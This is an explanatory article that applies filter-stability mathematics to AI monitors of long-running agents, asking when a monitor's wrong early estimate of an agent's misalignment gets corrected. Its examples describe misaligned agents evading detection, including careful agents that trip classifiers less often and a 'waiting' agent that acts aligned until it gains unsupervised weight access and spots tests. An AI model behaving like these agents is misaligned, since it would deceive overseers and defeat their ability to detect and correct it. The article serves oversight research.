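# Whether monitors of long-running AI agents recover from early misjudgments of hidden state

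## A monitor's running estimate of an agent's hidden state

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. It reads the result of each action before taking the next, sometimes for days or weeks. A monitor is a person, program or language model that watches the agent and estimates its hidden state, meaning something about the agent that nobody can see directly, such as whether it is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. An observation is what the monitor sees at each step, which may be an action, a log line or a flag from a classifier.

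A monitor has little evidence at first, so it will sometimes start with a wrong estimate. It may take a misaligned agent, one with aims its developer did not intend, for an aligned one, or the reverse. Later evidence may correct the mistake, or the mistake may distort the monitor's later estimates. Mathematicians have studied a version of this problem for decades under the name of filter stability. Their theorems hold for idealised models, and applying them to AI monitors is mostly inference. A theorem can establish what a monitor would do if its model of the agent were right, but finding out how actual monitors behave requires measurement.

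### How developers watch their agents

AI monitors, which developers often build from their own internal models, are now the main oversight of the agents that AI companies run in-house, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). The usual arrangement is offline monitoring, which GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes. After the agent acts, a separate model reads the transcript of what it did and flags anything suspicious. Human reviewers then examine the flagged activity and decide how to respond. OpenAI's version has several layers, which its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists as activation probes (small classifiers that work on a model's internal signals), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, finally, a human response.

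People delegate the reading because there is so much text. When the safety nonprofit METR investigated how a swarm of OpenAI agents had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*).

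Nobody can reread a record of that size every time the agent takes another step, so the monitor of a long deployment has to summarize what it has seen and update that summary with each new observation. Even if rereading took no effort, the monitor would have reason to carry a belief forward, because weak evidence can add up. Thirty strange commands in a week may prove a good deal even though one proves little, and a monitor that judged every hour afresh would miss the pattern.

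Tests of monitors do not always require a running estimate. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the monitor estimated the probability that each transcript deserved a flag, and METR set the threshold so that 5% of innocent runs crossed it. METR estimated that the tasks would take between two minutes and four hours. An agent that works for weeks can produce many transcripts, and somebody has to combine their scores. An early misjudgment can persist through that step even if each score is sound.

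Coverage is the best-documented part of what outsiders know about this monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside examination of OpenAI's system as it stood up to 21 July. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) gives the resulting estimate that 75% to 94% of agentic traffic from the strongest models was eligible for monitoring, and 99.2% for internal Codex coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand summarised an earlier OpenAI disclosure of what the monitors found over five months and tens of millions of coding trajectories. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI's own staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. In September 2026, OpenAI also published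 *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, says that to its knowledge only OpenAI and Anthropic have published anything about their offline monitoring, and that outsiders cannot judge from it whether the monitoring works. Both companies use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that their staff construct to contain harmful actions a misaligned model might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the flagged ones pass later filters and reach a human. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught everything that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish more figures, including the time between an attack and its detection. This figure is the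 most relevant to recovery, since a monitor that initially misjudges an agent as safe will tend to detect attacks late, and a detection rate on isolated transcripts cannot reveal that delay.

### The hidden Markov model and its filter

The standard mathematical description of the monitor's situation is the hidden Markov model. A hidden state changes at random from step to step, and its next value depends only on its present one. Each step also produces an observation, whose probabilities depend only on the current state. *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models* (Mehta, 2026) analyses the finite version, in which two tables of probabilities specify the model, one for the moves between states and one for the observations each state produces.

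The monitor begins with a prior, its belief about the agent's hidden state before any observation. A filter combines the prior with the observations so far to give a probability for each possible current state. Papanicolaou (2014), in *Stochastic Analysis Seminar on Filtering Theory*, distinguishes filtering from smoothing, which uses later observations to revise the estimate of an earlier state. A monitor that must decide today whether to let the agent continue is filtering, while an investigator who rereads the logs after an incident is smoothing.

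To illustrate the rule, suppose an agent is either aligned or misaligned. At every step it switches from one condition to the other with probability q = 0.001, the switch rate, so each condition lasts 1,000 steps on average. For instance, instructions planted on a web page might make an aligned agent misaligned, and a fresh start might make it aligned again. A classifier checks each step, flagging 5% of steps when the agent is aligned and 20% when it is misaligned.

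These numbers are illustrative, and the switch rates are equal in both directions only to keep the algebra short. The 5% matches METR's threshold, although METR's applies to whole transcripts. The 20% is deliberately modest because a single step gives a monitor far less evidence than a full transcript. Hall and Thompson found that the strongest AI auditors, working from full transcripts, caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and around 80% of sandbagging (hiding one's abilities) at a 5% false-positive rate.

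The filter makes two moves at each step. Let p be the probability of misaligned after the previous observation.

The first move, prediction, allows for a possible change of state. The agent is misaligned now if it was misaligned and stayed so, or if it was aligned and switched:

p′ = (1 − q)p + q(1 − p)

The second move, the update, applies Bayes' rule to the new observation. The rule multiplies the probability of each state by the probability which that state gives to the observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. After a flag:

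p_new = 0.20p′ / (0.20p′ + 0.05(1 − p′))

After a step without a flag, 0.80 replaces 0.20 and 0.95 replaces 0.05. Papanicolaou derives the filter in this order, and *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) gives the same recursion for any finite number of states. In Mehta's version, the update comes first because the observation depends on the state before the change.

The arithmetic gets easier in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of misaligned divided by the probability of aligned: x = log(p/(1 − p)). Even odds correspond to x = 0, a 1% probability of misaligned to x = −4.595, and 99% to x = +4.595. To translate the prediction, write the odds p′/(1 − p′) in full and divide top and bottom by 1 − p. Since p/(1 − p) is eˣ, the result is:

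x → log( ((1 − q)eˣ + q) / (q eˣ + 1 − q) )

The update becomes addition. A flag adds log(0.20/0.05) = 1.386, and a step without one adds log(0.80/0.95) = -0.172. One flag therefore offsets about eight steps without a flag. For comparison, an auditor with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate would add log 16 = 2.773 by flagging a whole transcript, exactly as much as two flagged steps here.

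The prediction formula pulls the log-odds towards zero. The pull is negligible near even odds, but at a 1% probability that the agent is misaligned it is 0.094, more than half of what a quiet step subtracts. However certain the monitor was, its log-odds after prediction lie between −6.907 and +6.907, because there is always a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agent has just switched.

Given the model, the single number x contains everything in the past record that bears on the agent's present state. A monitor that computes x exactly can therefore discard the old logs and carry only x forward without filtering any less accurately. Dixon states a related classical theorem, that the best available decisions depend on the history of observations only through the current belief.

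### Five steps by hand

Suppose a company tests its monitors by tossing a coin before a deployment. If the coin lands heads, a red team gives the agent a hidden goal. This time it lands heads, and the agent stays misaligned throughout. Two monitors with the same classifier and the same correct model watch the agent. The informed monitor takes the coin toss into account and starts with a 50% probability that the agent is misaligned, while the trusting monitor has no information about the toss and starts at 1%. The classifier flags only the third step, which is typical, since it flags a misaligned agent on one step in five on average.

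For the trusting monitor, eˣ starts at 0.0101. The first prediction gives (0.999 × 0.0101 + 0.001) / (0.001 × 0.0101 + 0.999) = 0.0111, whose logarithm is −4.501. The classifier raises no flag, so the monitor subtracts 0.172, and the log-odds become −4.672 (the last digit reflects rounding). The remaining steps follow the same procedure.

| Step | Observation | Trusting: after prediction | Trusting: after update | Trusting: probability of misaligned | Informed: after prediction | Informed: after update | Informed: probability of misaligned |
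|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | −4.595 | 1.0% | – | 0.000 | 50.0% |
| 1 | no flag | −4.501 | −4.672 | 0.9% | 0.000 | −0.172 | 45.7% |
| 2 | no flag | −4.571 | −4.743 | 0.9% | −0.172 | −0.343 | 41.5% |
| 3 | flag | −4.634 | −3.248 | 3.7% | −0.343 | 1.044 | 74.0% |
| 4 | no flag | −3.222 | −3.394 | 3.2% | 1.041 | 0.869 | 70.5% |
| 5 | no flag | −3.365 | −3.537 | 2.8% | 0.867 | 0.695 | 66.7% |

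After five steps, the informed monitor leans towards the truth, while the trusting monitor is still nearly sure of the opposite, although both have read the same evidence and calculated correctly. The gap between their log-odds has narrowed from 4.595 to 4.232, entirely because the prediction pulls harder on the more extreme belief. Each observation from the classifier adds the same amount to both log-odds, so it doesn't change the gap.

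Observations can still help. If flags keep coming, both monitors approach certainty, where a large gap in log-odds is a tiny difference in probability (99% and 99.99% differ by about 4.6 in log-odds). Whether two beliefs eventually converge depends on how quickly the changing state stops depending on its starting value and on how informative the observations are.

### Measuring the distance between two beliefs

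The choice of disagreement measure matters because log-odds and probabilities can give such different impressions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With only two states, it is the difference between the two probabilities that the agent is misaligned. By this measure, the two monitors move further apart, from 0.49 at the start to 0.64 after five steps.

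KL divergence measures, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), how badly one distribution stands in for another. If the informed monitor's probability of misaligned is p and the trusting monitor's is r, the divergence of the trusting belief from the informed one is

p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r))

The KL divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) = 1.614 nats at the start and 1.752 after five steps. Reversing the roles of the two beliefs changes the starting value to 0.637. The divergence grows without limit as the trusting monitor's starting belief approaches zero, and it is infinite at exactly zero. Even from zero, the prediction would raise that monitor's belief to 0.001 at the next step. If the agent could never switch, though, the belief would stay at zero after any number of flags, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the existing belief.

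KL divergence can rise on a single record, as it does here, without ruling out recovery. Mehta credits earlier work with the proof that relative entropy, another name for KL divergence, is a Lyapunov function for the filter, meaning a quantity that never increases as the filter runs. That result applies to the average over all the records the correct prior might generate, so anyone who tests a monitor on a handful of transcripts should expect to see some increases.

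Both measures apply to observations as well as to beliefs. The total variation distance between the classifier's one-step observations of an aligned and a misaligned agent is 0.15. The KL divergence between them, weighted by the misaligned agent's probabilities, is 0.20 × 1.386 − 0.80 × 0.172 = 0.140 nats. This is also how much a misaligned agent's step adds to the log-odds of misalignment on average. An aligned agent's step subtracts 0.094 on average, so each step gives somewhat stronger evidence of misalignment when the agent is misaligned than of alignment when it is aligned.

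### Wrong start, wrong model, lossy memory

The trusting monitor is wrong only because of its starting belief. Its model of the agent is correct and its memory is exact. Real monitors will often have other faults, which may look the same from outside because they can also lead a monitor to give a misaligned agent a low probability of misalignment.

Suppose instead that the monitor's model is wrong. It expects a misaligned agent to trip the classifier on 20% of steps, but this agent is careful and trips it on only 8%. The average step now adds 0.08 × 1.386 − 0.92 × 0.172, or about −0.047. The agent draws more flags than an aligned one would, but under the wrong model the evidence still counts in its favour. A better prior does not fix this, because the informed monitor would also drift towards "aligned".

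A monitor's estimate can also be wrong because its list of possible states is poorly chosen. Dixon, who writes about validating AI agents that manage investments, calls this state-space risk. In Dixon's case study, the agent kept assigning a high probability to a state named "Crisis" while markets were fairly calm, and Dixon suspects that the label covered several different kinds of uncertainty. A monitor runs a similar risk if it uses the single label "misaligned" for both an agent that cheats on its tests and an agent with a long-term plan, since their logs may have little in common.

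Lossy memory causes a different failure. The trusting monitor might be a language model that cannot keep the whole history in view and writes itself a note after each step. In this example, it writes "low risk" for any probability below 5%, and starts again from 1% when it reads that note. A flag raises its belief from 1% to 4.3%, so it writes "low risk" and starts the next step from 1%. The same happens after every later flag, so no number of flags can correct the estimate. A monitor with the same prior and model but an exact memory would pass even odds at the fourth flag in a row.

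The example is a caricature, but we can't assume that either human or language-model monitors have exact memory. Dixon treats a language model as an approximate filter and lists errors in its state estimates as filtering risk, separately from errors in the list of states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider it unrealistic that a human evaluator forms a probability distribution over everything an AI system might have done. They suggest that people think in terms of broader features of its behaviour, each present to a greater or lesser extent. The exact filter is therefore best used as a benchmark for both kinds of monitor. It gives the belief that the evidence supports under a stated model, and a monitor's distance from that belief can be measured.

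### Agreement and truth

A filter is stable if its estimates converge when it starts from different priors but receives the same observations. Mehta sets up the problem with a true prior, from which the initial state is drawn, and an incorrect prior, from which the filter starts. If the filter is stable, the monitor's estimate approaches the one it would have reached from the true prior.

Even the correctly started filter can be wrong about the agent, so this means less than it may seem. In the coin-toss example, about one misaligned agent in 87 gets through its first 20 steps without a flag. For such an agent, the informed monitor then puts the probability that it is misaligned at 3.6%, and the trusting monitor puts it at 0.5%. The total variation distance between their estimates has shrunk from 0.49 to 0.03, so the monitors nearly agree, but both are badly mistaken about this agent. The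 informed monitor's figure is still correct in the sense that 3.6% of all agents with such a record are misaligned.

Monitors can also come to agree without learning anything about the agent. If the classifier is broken and flags 5% of steps regardless of the agent's state, the updates change nothing. Each prediction still multiplies the difference between the two monitors' probabilities by 1 − 2q = 0.998, so after just under 2,000 steps they are within one percentage point of each other and close to 50%. The wrong starting estimate then has almost no effect, but both monitors' estimates are no more informative than a coin flip.

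## Checking whether a wrong starting belief will be corrected

With the broken classifier, the two monitors came to agree only because the agent might have switched. A working classifier gives them another reason to agree, since its flags are evidence for one belief over the other. *Discrete Time Nonlinear Filters with Informative Observations Are Stable* (Van Handel, 2008) treats these as separate mechanisms. A filter's prior can stop mattering because the hidden state no longer depends on where it started, which mathematicians call mixing, or because the observations gradually outweigh the prior. A developer can check for both before deployment, using only the two probability tables that make up the model.

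We assume for now that both tables are right and only the prior is wrong. Chigansky, Liptser and van Handel prove in *Intrinsic Methods in Filter Stability* that a filter can converge to the correct one in total variation distance only if its prior gives positive probability to every set of infinitely long records that has a positive probability of occurring. In the coin-toss example, a monitor that starts at exactly zero fails this requirement only if the agent can never switch.

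### Forgetting because the agent changes

Suppose that every state can lead to every other in a single step. Let m be the smallest transition probability and M the largest. By a theorem that Chigansky and colleagues present, the expected distance between the correctly started filter and the wrongly started one after n steps is at most

(M/m)(1 − m/M)ⁿ⁻¹

The distance ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice the total variation distance. The bound does not depend on the observations, so it holds for any classifier, good or bad.

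The proof looks backwards. Given the record, how much would the agent's present state reveal about its state at the start? Divide the correct prior by the mistaken one for each starting state. In the coin-toss example, this prior ratio is 50 for a misaligned start (0.5 against 0.01) and 0.505 for an aligned one. For any present state x, Bayes' rule then gives

correct belief in x / mistaken belief in x = (average prior ratio given the record and x) / (average prior ratio given the record)

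where both averages use the mistaken monitor's probabilities. If the present state reveals nothing about the start, the two averages are equal and the monitors agree. After one step the present state still reveals nearly everything. By the trusting monitor's reckoning, an agent that is misaligned now has a 91% chance of having started misaligned, against 0.001% for an agent that is aligned now.

Each further step reduces this difference. The chance of a misaligned start, given the present state, is a weighted average of the chances given each possible state one step earlier. Because every state can reach every other, the averages for different present states share at least m/M of their weight. The gap between the largest and smallest chances is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − m/M at each step. The leading factor M/m comes from a crude estimate of the gap after the first step.

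In the coin-toss example, m is 0.001 and M is 0.999. The bound stays above 2 for about 6,200 steps, during which it excludes nothing, and above 1 for about 6,900. Most of that delay comes from the factor M/m. Chigansky and colleagues also give a sharper bound, under which the total variation distance is at most (1 − m/M)ⁿ on every record. This holds because, given the record, two copies of the agent, one started from each prior, have a chance of at least m/M of landing in the same state at each step, and from then on they can move together. The sharper bound falls to one half after 692 steps and to 1% after about 4,600.

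Even the sharper bound works on a time scale of 1/q steps, where q is the switch rate, so it helps little with dispositions that rarely change, which may be the most important ones to monitor. Planted instructions can change an agent's disposition in the middle of a task, but a tendency that training left in the model's weights may last as long as the weights do. At a switch rate of one in a million, the sharper bound takes 693,000 steps to reach one half. If the switch rate is zero, m is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

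A wrong starting belief can be forgotten even if some states don't lead directly to every other. Suppose the hidden state has finitely many possible values and keeps moving among all of them without a fixed cycle. Chigansky and colleagues show that forgetting is then exponential in the long run if at least one state can lead to every state in a single step. A restart that could leave the agent in any condition would be such a state. Mixing conditions often fail for hidden quantities without upper or lower limits. In *Forgetting of the initial distribution for Hidden Markov Models*, Douc, Fort and colleagues require mixing only inside suitable regions, provided that most observations make states outside such a region improbable.

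### The gap in Kunita's proof

Ergodicity is a much weaker condition, but it does not guarantee that a filter will forget a wrong starting belief. A finite chain is ergodic if it eventually loses all trace of its starting state, even if moving between some states takes several steps. One would expect a filter that follows such a state to forget the start too. Kunita (1971) took a similar step for granted, assuming in effect that if the state's distant future alone carries no information about the start, then it adds none to what the observations provide.

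The assumption is false in general. Two pieces of information can each be useless alone but conclusive together, like a coded message and its key. This happens in Kaijser's four-state counterexample, where the chain is ergodic but the filter never forgets its starting belief.

Baxendale, Chigansky and Liptser pointed out the gap in 2004. By then other researchers had built on Kunita's work, including Ocone and Pardoux, whose proof of filter stability has the same gap. Chigansky and colleagues describe the gap as still not completely resolved, but they report a repair under slightly stronger assumptions. For a finite chain, ergodicity is enough if every observation has a positive probability in every state. The classifier in the coin-toss example meets this condition because it sometimes flags each kind of agent and sometimes doesn't. A developer therefore cannot rely on checking the transition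 table alone, unless the table meets one of the stronger mixing conditions.

### A limited budget for wrong predictions

Observations can correct a mistaken prior even if the agent never changes. Let D be the KL divergence of the mistaken belief from the correct one at some step, and let d be the KL divergence between the predictions the two beliefs give for the next observation.

Each belief, combined with the shared model, gives a joint distribution for the agent's present state, its next state and the next observation. The model's contribution is the same in both and cancels when one divides them, so the divergence between the joint distributions is exactly D. Ignoring the present state can only reduce it. By the chain rule for KL divergence, what remains splits into the divergence between the predictions of the observation and the expected divergence between the beliefs after the monitors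 have seen it:

D ≥ d + E[D after the next observation]

The expected divergence therefore falls by at least d at every step.

At the first step of the coin-toss example, the informed monitor assigns a flag a probability of 12.5% and the trusting monitor assigns it 5.2%, so d is 0.040 nats. The divergence starts at 1.614 nats. A flag would raise it to 2.035, and a step without a flag would lower it to 1.456, for an average of 1.528. Of the average fall of 0.086 nats, 0.040 comes from the classifier and 0.046 from the chance that the agent has switched.

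Summing the inequality over a whole deployment shows that the expected total of the d's is at most the initial divergence. Clark, Ocone and Coumarbatch proved a continuous-time version. Chigansky and colleagues emphasise that this version does not assume that the hidden state mixes.

If the agent starts in a state to which the monitor gave a probability of 1 in 10,000, the initial divergence between the monitor and an ideal one that knew the starting state is log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. However long the deployment lasts, the monitor's predictions can fall short of the ideal monitor's by no more than 9.2 nats in total, on average. This is because the monitor put a ten-thousandth of its weight on the true starting state, so it gives every record at least a ten-thousandth of the probability that the ideal monitor gives it. The limit grows slowly as the prior becomes more extreme. A prior of one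 in a million raises it to only 13.8 nats.

For an agent that is misaligned and can never switch, the budget limits the number of steps on which the monitor assigns misalignment a probability of 50% or less. On each such step, the monitor predicts a flag with probability at most 12.5%, while the true rate is 20%, so it loses at least 0.022 nats. A monitor that initially gives misalignment a probability of 1 in 10,000 will therefore have at most about 413 such steps on average. Recovery will usually be much faster, because a monitor that is nearly sure of the wrong answer loses 0.140 nats per step.

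The budget limits wrong predictions, however, and a wrong belief uses none of it if it predicts the same observations as the truth. For example, an agent might behave exactly like an aligned one until a rare opportunity arises. Until then, a monitor that wrongly believes the agent is aligned makes no prediction errors, so it has no evidence for revising that belief.

A quantity that never rises on average may still level off above zero, and Chigansky and colleagues judge that ruling this out is not much easier than proving stability directly. *Stochastic Observability and Filter Stability under Several Criteria* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2018) showed that the two problems are essentially the same. When the initial divergence is finite, the expected KL divergence goes to zero if and only if the expected total variation distance does.

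### When the same predictions imply the same belief

The total extra prediction error from a wrong starting belief is finite, so the extra error per step must shrink toward zero, and the two monitors eventually predict the next observation almost identically. They may still disagree about the agent's hidden state, depending on the model. A model is observable if two different starting beliefs never assign the same probabilities to all possible observation records. Chigansky and colleagues show that observability is enough for filter stability in a finite model.

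The formal definition gives developers little idea how to check it, so McDonald and Yüksel propose a definition that leads to a test. It requires that, for any function of the hidden state, the observations can be scored so that the expected score in each state equals the function's value or comes as close to it as one likes. In the coin-toss example, scoring each flag +6.33 and each step without a flag −0.33 gives an average of 0 for an aligned agent and 1 for a misaligned one. A finite model meets this requirement with single observations exactly when the rank of the observation table equals the number of states, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others.

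A yes-or-no classifier cannot pass this single-observation test with three states, because its table has only two columns. Suppose that agents never change state, and that the classifier flags 5% of steps by an aligned agent, 20% by an agent that cheats on its tests, and 12.5% by an agent with a long-term plan. A monitor that assigns 50% probability to each of the first two states predicts a flag with probability 12.5%, and so does a monitor that is certain of the long-term plan.

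These beliefs give different probabilities for pairs of steps. The undecided monitor assigns a probability of 2.1% to two flags in a row, the average of 0.05² and 0.20², while the monitor that is certain of a plan assigns 1.6%. The model is therefore observable over two steps. If the cheating agent and the planning agent had the same flag rate, no record of any length would distinguish them.

The order of observations can matter as well as their frequency. McDonald and Yüksel construct a four-state model in which the probabilities of the observation at each separate step do not identify the starting belief, however many steps one includes, but the joint probabilities of the first two observations do. This suggests that a monitor's summary that records only how often each kind of flag occurred may discard the evidence that would have corrected the prior. However, the computation needed to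 check joint probabilities grows quickly. For a yes-or-no classifier, the number of columns doubles with each additional step and reaches 1,024 after ten.

Van Handel's own theorem requires no conditions on how the hidden state moves. It assumes that each observation is a reading of the state plus random noise, and that the reading would identify the state without the noise. Under mild conditions on the noise, which Gaussian noise satisfies, the wrongly started filter converges to the correct one in a slightly weaker sense than total variation. This holds whether the state stays fixed forever or drifts without limit, and however strong the noise is. Earlier results of this kind required a sufficiently strong signal.

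The theorem requires numerical observations, so it doesn't cover yes-or-no flags. An activation probe comes closer to meeting the theorem's requirements if its score is a noisy measurement of some continuous quantity in the agent, but a developer would first have to show that it is.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and van Handel gives an example in which the rate is not exponential. The hidden state is a fixed number, each observation adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, and two monitors start from Gaussian priors with different means and the same variance s. After n observations, the gap between their estimates has shrunk by a factor of 1 + sn. With s = 1, it takes 99 observations to reduce the gap a hundredfold and another 900 to reduce it tenfold again. With s = 0.01, which makes the priors ten times as narrow, the first hundredfold reduction takes 9,900 observations. Evidence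 eventually outweighs a confident prior in this example, but the number of observations needed is proportional to 1/s.

### A test that uses both tables

*Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2019) gives a condition that guarantees an exponential rate. It uses both tables, whereas a mixing bound leaves out what the classifier contributes and van Handel's theorem leaves out how the agent changes. The condition relies on the Dobrushin coefficient of each table, which measures how much the table's rows overlap. The overlap between two rows is the sum of the smaller entry in each column, and the coefficient is the smallest overlap between any pair of rows. It is 1 if all the rows are identical and 0 if some pair has no overlap.

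Let a be the coefficient of the transition table and b that of the observation table. The filter's prediction move multiplies the total variation distance between two beliefs by 1 − a at most. Its update can push the beliefs apart, even on average, but McDonald and Yüksel prove that it multiplies the expected distance by 2 − b at most. In a three-state example of theirs, one observation increases the expected distance by about 24%, where the bound would allow 80%. The filter forgets its prior exponentially if the contraction outweighs the possible expansion:

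(1 − a)(2 − b) < 1

The coin-toss example fails this test. The transition table gives a = 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002, the observation table gives b = 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85, and the product is 0.998 × 1.15 = 1.148. For the example to pass with this classifier, the agent would have to switch on more than 6.5% of steps, or about once every 15.

Yet we already know from the mixing theorem that the filter in the example is stable, so failing the test does not mean that a filter is unstable. The test also favours poor classifiers. The broken classifier, with b = 1, passes with a product of 0.998, while a perfect classifier, with b = 0, fails with 1.996, although it would correct both monitors at the first observation. McDonald and Yüksel note this oddity and trace it to a step in their proof that discards the information in the observations.

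If a is above one half, the condition holds for any observation table, but in the coin-toss example a is that high only when the switch rate is above 25%. The test is therefore most useful for states that change quickly, such as which subtask an agent is working on, and monitors of lasting dispositions will seldom pass it.

### One theorem for finite models

Mehta covers both mechanisms with a single proof for models with finitely many states and observations. Suppose that the true prior and the mistaken one rule out the same states. The filter is then stable if the model has any one of these properties:

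- The state is ergodic, and every observation has a positive probability in every state.
- The model is observable.
- The model is detectable, meaning that whatever the observations cannot reveal fades by itself as the state changes, and every observation has a positive probability in every state.

The theorem uses a measure of distance called chi-squared divergence. When the expected chi-squared divergence goes to zero, the expected KL divergence and expected total variation distance do too.

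The coin-toss example has all three properties. If the agent can never switch, the state is no longer ergodic, but the classifier still makes the model observable. If only the classifier is broken, the model is no longer observable, but the state is still ergodic. A wrong prior persists only if the classifier is broken and the agent can never switch.

Mehta acknowledges that earlier methods had already established when such filters are stable. The new proof adds a quantity that decreases, with an explicit formula for the decrease. The calculation starts with the ratio of the correct belief to the mistaken one, taken for each state at the end of a record. The next step is to find the expected value of this ratio at the agent's final state, for each state in which the agent could have begun. If every expected value is 1, the error in the prior has no remaining effect. The variance of these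 expected values, weighted by the mistaken prior, measures how much effect remains.

Mehta follows the expected ratio backwards from the end of the record to its start and shows that its variance never increases at any step. The variance lost at each step is the sum of two terms. One comes from the random movement of the state and is zero if the agent can never switch. The other comes from the differences that observations make. The central lemma shows that, under any of the three properties, if the variance does not fall over a short window of steps, it must already be zero. In the coin-toss example, the window is a single step. The argument from KL divergence lacked such a result, since a divergence that never rises on average might still stop falling before it reaches zero. Mehta also proves a converse, that the lemma can hold for every prior and every window length only if the model is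 detectable.

For each belief that the monitor might hold, Mehta defines a Poincaré constant, which gives the smallest proportional loss of variance per step. Computing it for a given model and belief means solving an eigenvalue problem, which one can do by hand when there are two states. In the coin-toss example, the variance falls by at least 5.5% per step when the monitor's belief in misalignment is 50%, and by at least 9.5% when it is 1%. If the agent can never switch, the figures are 5.1% and 0.46%. The possibility of a switch therefore makes a confident monitor much easier to correct, even when switches are rare. These figures are averages over the records that the mistaken monitor expects, so they may understate how quickly the record of an agent it has misjudged would correct it.

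A rate for the whole deployment requires the constants to stay above some fixed positive number. They do if the state can eventually reach every value from every other without following a fixed cycle, and if every observation is always possible. Under these conditions, the monitor's belief in each state has a positive lower bound. If the agent's disposition never changes, an observable model lets the monitor become ever more certain, so its belief has no such bound. The guaranteed loss can then shrink towards zero, as it does in the two-state example. Mehta leaves the general analysis of these cases to future work.

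## Recognising early errors that observation cannot remove

A monitor can have a correct model, update its beliefs exactly, and still keep an early error for the whole deployment. The error can persist if the monitor's prior rules out the true state, if a false state would produce the same observations as the true one, or if evidence stops arriving before it outweighs the prior. It can also persist when the hidden state keeps changing but the observations never reveal its starting value.

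### Priors of exactly zero

If an agent can never switch between aligned and misaligned, a monitor that assigns misalignment a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because each flag only multiplies that zero by 0.20. A monitor that starts at one in a million can recover, even though its first estimate is almost as wrong. If a misaligned agent trips the classifier on 20 of its first 100 steps, that record is (0.20/0.05)²⁰ × (0.80/0.95)⁸⁰, or about 1.2 million, times as probable as it would be for an aligned agent. This raises the probability of misalignment from one in a million to 54%, and another hundred steps with the same number of flags raise it to more than 99.9999%.

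Absolute continuity separates these priors. The true prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the monitor's if everything the monitor considers impossible really is impossible. With finitely many states, this means the monitor must give some probability to every state in which the agent could start. Chigansky and colleagues warn that choosing a prior that meets this condition takes some knowledge of the true one.

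A monitor can sometimes detect that it has wrongly ruled out a state. If it is certain that an agent has no network access and then sees a packet leave, that observation has probability zero under every state it still considers possible, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. The classifier's flags never cause this failure, because it flags aligned agents too. A monitor that is certain the agent is aligned can treat every flag as a false positive, and no finite record of flags is impossible under its belief. Only an infinite record would contradict the belief, because the monitor is certain that the share of flags will settle at 5% when it will actually settle at 20%.

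A monitor could give a state a prior of zero by accident. If it stores its beliefs as whole percentages, it rounds 0.3% to zero. A state missing from its list of possible states also has, in effect, a prior of zero.

Giving zero prior probability to a state the monitor lists does no lasting harm if the influence of the agent's starting state fades over time and every observation is possible in every state. Chigansky and colleagues show that, under these conditions, the same infinite records are possible under any two priors. Gassiat, Landelle and Moulines (2008), in *Forgetting of the Initial Distribution for Non-Ergodic Hidden Markov Chains*, bound the distance between filters started from any two priors, even when the hidden state can wander without limit. Their bound requires that every observation be possible in every state, and that each observation indicate a region of states within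 which the next move depends little on the current state.

### Agents that have behaved identically so far

Suppose that a misaligned agent would pursue its own goal only if it gained unsupervised access to its weights, which has never happened. Until then it acts exactly as an aligned agent would, so the classifier flags 5% of its steps, the same rate as for an aligned agent. Call this agent "waiting", and assume that agents never switch. A flag multiplies the odds of waiting against aligned by 0.05/0.05 = 1, and a step without a flag multiplies them by 0.95/0.95 = 1. If a trusting monitor starts with a 1% probability that the agent is waiting and a wary monitor starts with 20%, neither probability will have changed after a million steps.

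*Observability and nonlinear filtering* (van Handel, 2007) treats starting beliefs as equivalent if no amount of data can distinguish them. Applying this to AI agents is an inference, but it requires only Bayes' rule.

Neither monitor has updated wrongly. The trusting monitor is right if one in a hundred agents with such a record is waiting, and the wary monitor is right if one in five is. Neither has evidence about which rate is true, and the record cannot supply it, because a waiting agent would have been just as quiet. A monitor would therefore be wrong to grow more confident with every quiet month.

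Further observations can widen the disagreement between the two monitors. Suppose the possibilities also include an openly misaligned agent with a flag rate of 20%, and both monitors give it a prior of 10%. The trusting monitor still gives "waiting" 1%, and the wary monitor gives it 20%. A long record with a 5% flag rate rules out open misalignment, so each monitor redistributes that 10% among the remaining possibilities in proportion to their probabilities. The probability of "waiting" rises to 1.1% for the trusting monitor and 22.2% for the wary one. Van Handel proves that monitors' estimates converge for any quantity whose average follows from the statistics of the observations. In this example, that includes the probability of open misalignment but not the probability of waiting.

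A new source of evidence can separate the two monitors' hypotheses only if its observations are more or less probable for a waiting agent than for an aligned one. One candidate is a test that simulates access to the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that a waiting agent misuses the access in 30% of tests and an aligned agent does something that looks similar in 1%. One misuse adds log 30 = 3.40 to the log-odds that the agent is waiting, which raises the trusting monitor's probability from 1% to 23% and the wary monitor's from 20% to 88%. A test without misuse subtracts 0.35, so ten in a row lower the wary monitor's probability from 20% to 0.8%. But a waiting agent that can recognise the test may behave as an aligned agent would, and then the likelihood ratio is 1 again.

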